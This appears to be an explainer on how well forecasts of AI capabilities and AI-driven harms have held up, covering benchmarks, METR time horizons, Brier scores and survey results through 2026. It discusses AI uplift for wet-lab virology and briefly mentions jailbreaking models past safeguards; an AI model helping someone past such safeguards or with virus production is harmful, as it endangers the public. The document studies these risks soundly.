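# How accurate predictions about the timing of AI risks have been, and how much weight to give reactions to new models

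## What is being predicted, and how can a prediction about AI risk be checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, whether because people misuse them, they fail, or they act against their makers' intentions. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and members of the public have been predicting for years when AI would become capable of dangerous things and when harm would follow. Many of them gave dates, and enough of those dates have passed to assess how accurate the predictions were. A forecast is a prediction, usually with a probability or a date, that people can later check against what happened.

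Forecasts about AI risk are hard to check, partly because "AI is becoming dangerous" can mean several things. In biology, it might mean that a chatbot on sale today can coach someone through a difficult virus experiment, or that chatbots will be able to by some date. It might also mean that an epidemic will kill a great many people in a particular year, or that engineered diseases threaten humanity's survival this century.

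| Kind of statement | Biology example | How to check it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a system can do today | This model matches expert virologists on a troubleshooting test | Run the test | Weeks |
| What systems will do by a date | Some model will match them by the end of 2027 | Run the test on the best models at that date | Weeks after the date |
| When a given harm will occur | An epidemic that people caused kills over 100,000 in 2028 | Count the deaths and establish the origin | After 2028, and much later if the origin is in dispute |
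| How things turn out over decades | Engineered pathogens cause human extinction by 2100 | Wait | Decades, and if the answer is yes, nobody is left to check |

Two predictions about AI can seem to conflict and both be right if they are about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. AGI here means roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. The researcher is predicting when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, while the economist is predicting when it will change the economy.

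### Testing what a system can do

The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One of the best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of how well a model can provide practical help troubleshooting wet-lab virology, meaning experiments on real biological material. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, but they become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues point out that questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to popular tests, and scores bunch near the top until the test no longer distinguishes between models.

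A good score also doesn't show whether the model helps anybody. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it, and researchers have to run an experiment on people to measure it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes one in which the nonprofit Active Site split 153 novices at random into two groups. Everyone got lab materials, minimal instructions and the internet, and one group also got several large language models. Over eight weeks, Active Site recorded who could complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. If 5% had succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the uplift would have been fivefold, or 20 percentage points. Both figures are useful because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is also fivefold, but only 0.4 percentage points.

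Many forecasts of general ability, as opposed to ability in biology, now use a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it crosses 80%.

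A system with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the horizon is not how long the system works alone, as people often assume. Horizons also differ by type of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on reading the screen. It put the historical error at about a factor of two each way, so a measured four hours could be as little as two or as much as eight. Fithian (2026) refitted the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

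Even a statement about the present takes time to check. A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and an uplift trial takes months, by which time the model's developer may have released a newer one.

### Turning a worry into a question

"AI will soon make bioweapons much easier to build" is too vague for anyone ever to prove wrong. "Soon" could mean two years or twenty, and it is unclear who would find them easier to build, or by how much.

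Whoever writes a forecast question has to decide in advance what will count as yes and what will count as no. These rules are the resolution criteria, and the question is resolved when someone applies them. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus hosted the question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). Forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system that scored "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk before the company added safeguards. The question opened on 4 December 2024 and had a resolution date of 1 January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in its analysis of the survey behind the question that OpenAI's framework reserved "High" for a model that either lets an expert develop a new kind of threat or gives anyone with basic training enough help to create a threat.

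This precision has two drawbacks. The question is about what OpenAI reports, so a forecaster has to estimate both the capability and the company's willingness to publish an awkward finding. The criteria also depend on a framework that the company can rewrite. The same survey included a question about OpenAI's risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, and the question ended without an answer.

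Questions about harm raise a different difficulty, because the events they describe can happen without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The later survey by Parry and colleagues accepted $1 trillion of damage as an alternative to the death threshold, and counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks as "human-caused". The RAND Forecasting Initiative has a question with a deadline of 1 January 2030 that counts only an engineered biological entity, which excludes the deliberate release of a natural virus. A leak from a laboratory that had never used AI could resolve all three questions as yes, and people would then argue about whether AI had contributed.

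One way to account for AI is to make a conditional forecast, which gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens first. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of the epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI were to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The difference is the expert's opinion of how much that capability matters. It is still an opinion, because an attack also requires someone to want to do it, get the materials, do the lab work and release the result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses historical cases and expert judgement to account for those steps. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a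 pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack.

Most forecasts that span decades can't be resolved soon enough for anyone alive today to use the result. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study, the Forecasting Research Institute collected probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens, which Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. In a separate project, the institute brought together people who disagreed about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. This is a sensible workaround, but it tests the reasons behind the long-run forecast rather than the forecast itself.

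### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

Many forecasts are given as a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. A median of 2035 leaves a 50% chance that it happens later or never. The same forecaster might give a 15% chance by 2028, so an arrival that year would surprise them but would be only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. A forecast is easier to check if it also includes a range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a January forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

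Surveys add a second median, the middle answer in a group. If five people answer 2028, 2030, 2034, 2045 and 2090, the group's median is 2034, but the average is 2045 because the last answer is so late. The median also doesn't show how much people disagree, which here is by as much as 62 years.

People first check probability forecasts for calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10% chance, about five should occur. If fifteen do, the forecaster was too confident that they wouldn't. A single event can't show this, because a forecaster who gave 10% to something that then happened may have been either unlucky or badly wrong.

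Calibration also isn't enough by itself. Suppose half of a hundred questions come out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time has perfect calibration and has told you nothing. The Brier score deals with this. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

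If you gave an event 10% and it happened, you score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Had you said 60%, you would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the 10% forecast earns 0.01 and the 60% forecast 0.36. Averaging over many questions gives a forecaster's overall score. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes, answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25, which makes a handy bar to clear. (Some authors use an older version of the formula that doubles every number, so it pays to check before comparing scores across studies.)

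Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that squaring the difference rewards honest forecasts. If you believe an event has a 10% chance of happening, reporting 10% gives you an expected score of 0.09, while reporting 0% gives 0.10 and reporting 30% gives 0.13. Lower scores are better, so you do best by reporting what you believe. With the unsquared difference, you would get a better expected score by rounding down to 0%.

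The score works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the first is right and 86% if the second is. The ratio of those chances, called the likelihood ratio, is only about 1.13, so ten years without an epidemic barely help show which forecaster is right, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five. This is a major reason why capability forecasts have a real track record and forecasts of catastrophe have very little of one.

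### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, such as AI researchers or virologists. Superforecasters are chosen for a proven record of accuracy, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. Studies often survey both groups. Parry and colleagues, for example, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the US public. It isn't obvious which group to trust when they disagree. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise over the other, because there is no settled question on which to compare them, and skill at one-year questions may not carry over to AGI.

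Leaders of AI companies see internal results that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Their predictions in interviews seldom come with criteria for judging whether they came true.

Online communities such as Metaculus and Manifold pool guesses from anyone who chooses to take part, using scoring rules or a betting market. They react within days, while a survey may take a year. However, a "community" figure can come from very few people; at one point, the figure for the OpenAI question above came from nine. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these sites lean toward early AGI dates, because a definition narrow enough to settle a question is usually easier to meet. Participants are also self-selected. The survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 participants, who came mostly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo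 human workers at every task by 2030.

The public mostly appears in opinion polls, which tend to measure worry and expectation without asking for probabilities that anyone could score.

### Warnings that people act on

Suppose a biologist warns that AI will let amateurs make influenza and that an epidemic will follow. Governments and companies respond with safeguards, and there is no epidemic. The biologist's prediction counts as false, but we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the warning prevented an epidemic or there was never any danger.

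People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chipmakers adopted as a schedule and then worked to meet. Their efforts made the forecast look more prescient than it was, whereas a warning looks less accurate when people heed it.

A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving the risk both with and without the response. In the biology study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median forecast was then 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the safeguards have a 70% chance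 of adoption would give a single forecast of about 0.66%, but readers could not tell how much of that reflected a view about biology and how much a view about politics.

When a forecast gives separate numbers for a world with safeguards and a world without them, a scorer can check which conditions came about and ignore the other number. But if governments adopt the safeguards, nobody can score the actual warning, which was the forecast for the world without them. Comparing the two numbers can also mislead. Governments might adopt screening because the threat had turned out worse than expected, and then the world with safeguards could have more epidemics than the world without them, even if every safeguard worked.

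When a predicted harm doesn't happen, only indirect evidence can support the claim that the warning prevented it, such as whether the predicted capability appeared on schedule, whether safeguards were in place before the harm was expected, and whether screeners caught anyone trying to order something they shouldn't have. Without such evidence, "we prevented it" is an excuse anyone could give for a failed prediction.

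## How well have experts and forecasters predicted what AI systems would be able to do?

Experts and forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Researchers have scored three large sets of AI forecasts since 2022, and in each one AI systems reached several benchmark scores sooner than the median forecaster expected. The size of the error varies a lot. A self-selected group of people who follow AI closely did well on most benchmarks a year ahead, while AI researchers asked about famous open problems in mathematics were off by almost thirty years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unexpectedly early progress among the things that make every AI risk worse, because safety measures then arrive late.

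### Forecasts from just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could settle 38 of the 172 questions, and it scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

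Four of the settled questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests. MATH is a set of school competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY a reading test with long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

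| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Superforecasters average 0.081 on the general questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, though an average that low can still include an occasional very bad score. The two groups' Brier scores on the Olympiad question differ little because both forecasts were so far off. The likelihood ratio shows the difference more clearly, since the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that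 the superforecasters did.

These four failures were not separate, because better language models drove all four outcomes. Anyone who misjudged how fast those models would improve was likely to miss on every question. The superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four outcomes happened, and the experts' numbers about 2 in 1,000, but only if the outcomes had been independent. Forecasts from 2021 had already turned out too low on MATH, where the best score was 94.8% on 1 January 2025, the figure used to settle a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021).

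People did much better once the event was closer. On Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), which opened in August 2024, 21 forecasters had a median of December 2025, with a quarter of their probability before the end of June that year. (Their question was slightly different, as it required a model that the public could use.)

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance. Experts were clearly more accurate on the AI questions, but superforecasters were more accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that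 capture carbon dioxide from the air took in 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field, and the same could easily be true of surveys of people who work on hydrogen. The experts' greater accuracy on four AI questions is therefore weak evidence that they have better judgement about AI.

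The institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In a class of 100, a student that far below the middle would rank about third from the bottom.

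The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Scores on AI benchmarks like MATH do change, often fairly steadily, so "no change" is a very poor forecast for them, and trend extrapolation is the better rule to compare with human judgement.

### One year ahead

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The group leaned strongly towards expecting fast progress, with 90% expecting machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

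| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
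| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level rises from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level rises from medium to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk level rises from medium to high | Medium | 40% chance | No answer, as OpenAI dropped the category |
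| OpenAI's model autonomy risk level rises from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but the survey's timing makes them look slightly better than they were. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. People who answered in the first weeks had to foresee a twentyfold rise over the year, while people who answered in January had to foresee less than a doubling. The median forecast of 40% combines both groups, although the early respondents had a much harder task. The RE-Bench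 result is also uncertain, because it comes from a model that had attempted only five of the seven problems, and newer models might have scored higher.

Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. After reading explanations from a few dozen participants, Epoch AI suspects that many judged by how hard the tasks sounded instead of extrapolating from past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were too high. Some forecasters had pointed out that scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start rising steeply, which is usually true. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model, but had no firm explanation for why the best single model stopped near 81%.

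People who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think machines will take decades to replace workers, if they believe the benchmarks measure little that matters for the job.

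The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% on the three OpenAI risk levels that can be scored, for Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average of 0.26 is marginally worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill. The 30% was low because many participants doubted that models would soon give real help to people with only basic training in a field like biology.

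The median revenue forecast was little more than half the true figure. Part of the error came from the starting figure participants saw, $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so a correct starting figure would have closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected public concern to rise sharply, but it hardly changed.

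### Expert forecasts that events overtook within months

People who sign up for an AI survey through a newsletter about AI may not resemble experts in general. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is broader, with more than 300 experts, including academic computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to send the panel new questions roughly every month until 2028. Participants give probabilities and ranges and explain their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement among them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

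In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the best score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, five years early, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

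The percentages make this advance look larger than it was, because the set had only 15 problems and each one is worth almost seven points. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved only one problem, but had solved three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a modest advance on that combined total. Still, the experts had expected that no single model would reach 14%, or about two problems, until some time in 2026.

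When the panel first considered FrontierMath in 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate it (score near the top) by the end of 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Todd reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

The forecasts of METR's time horizon became outdated the fastest. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of the year, when the best measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.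 Todd had predicted 6 hours for the end of the year and in October thought that was on track. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, but at 50% success rather than 80% (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Todd also compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026, and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies mostly predicted it a little too early. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

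This is an informal exercise, and Todd has a stake in the answer, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare. But Todd's own forecasts are graded by the same standard, and of the five made for the panel, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow. The ranking may also be going out of date. In the spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's.

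One much-quoted result from the panel can't be scored like this. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. But the question had asked what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest of three to reality. An expert could answer 25% whether they were nearly certain of that share or only guessing, and in neither case would the answer be the probability that the scenario comes true. The closest of the three scenarios could also still get many details wrong. Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording.

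### Open problems in mathematics

The largest forecasting error so far is in research mathematics. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran the survey reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024. All respondents had published at a leading AI venue. The survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

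In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's Claude model, is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

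A median of 2054 allows for some chance of an early solution. If the researchers thought the yearly chance was constant, 50% by 2054 means about 2.3% a year, or between 4% and 5% by November 2026. Bad luck for the forecasters could explain one solution in that time, but it less easily explains two in three months, even though the same advance in AI led to both. Mathematicians' ordinary work was changing over the same months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

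The researchers' estimates had not been getting more accurate, either. In the 2023 edition, they expected the same milestone in 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. So the expected date moved a few years later while the models improved. Yet in the same surveys, the expected date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 in the 2023 one. Sarma and colleagues note that answers in these surveys also change substantially when the question is framed differently. The researchers probably don't base their dates on a detailed picture of how AI will develop, since the dates change so much with the wording of the question and so little with new models.

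Other groups made better forecasts about mathematics, though still not good ones. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea.

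Researchers don't always err in this direction. In the 2016 edition of the same survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that, on a first pass, their forecasts for the next six years were "just right".

### Old trends and straight lines

Why were so many recent forecasts too low? Todd gives two reasons for Todd's own errors, and both fit the wider record.

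One reason forecasts have been too low is that forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that it would last. Todd's forecasts from that time often fell halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and progress then followed the fast one. Cotra made a similar compromise a year later. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised her forecast to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. Within two months METR had measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative.

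The panel's spring 2026 forecasts fit the old trend almost perfectly. From 20 April to the end of the year is about 8.4 months. If a horizon of 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, roughly the 2019–2025 pace, the result is

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

which is the median expert's forecast. If it doubles every four months, the result is

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours,

which is close to Todd's. The experts may have got to 3.4 hours by some other route. But their forecast for the eight-hour horizon was slower than either trend. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, which means about 17 months at the old pace, or September 2027. Their median was 2030.

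Forecasters who follow the time horizon closely have been shortening the doubling time they assume. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why Kokotajlo had cut it from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. One reason was that METR's revised set of tasks gave a faster trend than the old one. These forecasters are among the most bullish, but even their revisions didn't go far enough. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in the autumn "very unexpected".

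Todd's other reason is about how to read a percentage. Going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark looks like a tiny step, the same size as going from 10% to 12%. In terms of how much better the system has become, it is more like going from 10% to 20%. A better scale is the odds, the share of problems a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. At 2% the odds are 0.020 and at 4% they are 0.042, about twice as high. From 10% to 20% the odds also roughly double, from 0.11 to 0.25. From 10% to 12% they rise by less than a quarter. If a system improves at a steady rate on this scale, its odds multiply by the same factor each year. (The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, then rises in a straight line.)

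Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 10% in a year. A forecaster could extend the percentages, which adds five points a year, or the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 each year.

| Year | Adding five points a year | Multiplying the odds by 2.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 51% |
| 5 | 30% | 69% |
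| 6 | 35% | 82% |

The two readings are hard to tell apart for the first couple of years but differ by 47 points by the sixth year. Log-odds also give a better sense of the size of a forecasting error. The AI Digest forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench. Measured in log-odds, they expected only about half of the actual progress on that benchmark and about three-quarters of the actual progress on OSWorld.

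Forecasting with log-odds still takes judgement, because someone has to choose where the trend starts. FrontierMath stood at 40.7% at the end of 2025. Measured from the 2% record before o3, the odds had multiplied by about 34 in a year, and another year of the same growth would give 96%. If the trend starts instead with o3's 24%, only weeks later, the odds had multiplied by 2.2, and another year would give 60%. The best score was 94% by September 2026, so the earlier starting point gave a far closer forecast, but it isn't obvious that a sensible forecaster would have chosen it at the time. Careful forecasters try not to treat a single jump like o3's as part of a trend, and the SWE-bench forecasters, who expected the steep part of the curve to carry scores close to the top, ended up too high.

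### Were the benchmarks bound to move?

These studies may exaggerate how much people underestimate AI, because their questions may come from areas of AI that were about to improve quickly. Researchers write new benchmarks when existing ones become too easy, and they want tests that current systems fail but the next few generations might pass. Survey organisers then choose from the benchmarks that people are talking about, so a test that no system will make progress on for twenty years seldom gets into a survey.

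This is a good reason not to generalise from benchmarks to everything else, though it doesn't excuse the forecasters, who knew which benchmark each question was about and could have allowed for how people choose them. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on the other indicators. Participants in the AI Digest survey didn't underestimate everything either, since they overestimated public concern. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

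The choice of benchmarks can explain some of the underestimation, but little of what happened in mathematics or in AI companies' sales. Nobody designed the Mathematical Olympiad or the Riemann hypothesis to measure AI, and forecasters missed by more on those than on most benchmarks. The companies' revenue exceeded the forecasts of two separate groups. The panel's participants mostly expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

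The sceptics' best evidence concerns long, messy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Naam is criticising people who extend METR's curve to real research. The panel's forecasters had the easier job of predicting only METR's own number, and their forecasts were too low. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still been very wrong about how much of a research project a company can hand over to an AI.

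## Have predicted harms arrived when forecasters expected?

The worst harms predicted from AI, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, haven't happened. Most forecasts of these harms are for dates still in the future, so there is little to score yet. Forecasters do have a record on the steps that lead to such harms, and they have been wrong in both directions. In biology, they expected AI to match expert virologists at least five years later than it did, but they expected it to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did. Experts warned of a flood of AI fakes in the 2024 US election, but campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made advertisements until the 2026 midterms.

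### A biology test that AI passed early

For the 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert forecast for the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3% in general and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

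The participants' median prediction was that AI would reach that level after 2030. Most experts expected the other capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then compared AI with five teams of virologists. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was doing as well as the best team. AI had probably also reached the survey's threshold for answering long questions about biological threats. This error stands out even among benchmark forecasts, because AI reached the virologists' level within months of the survey, years earlier than the participants had predicted.

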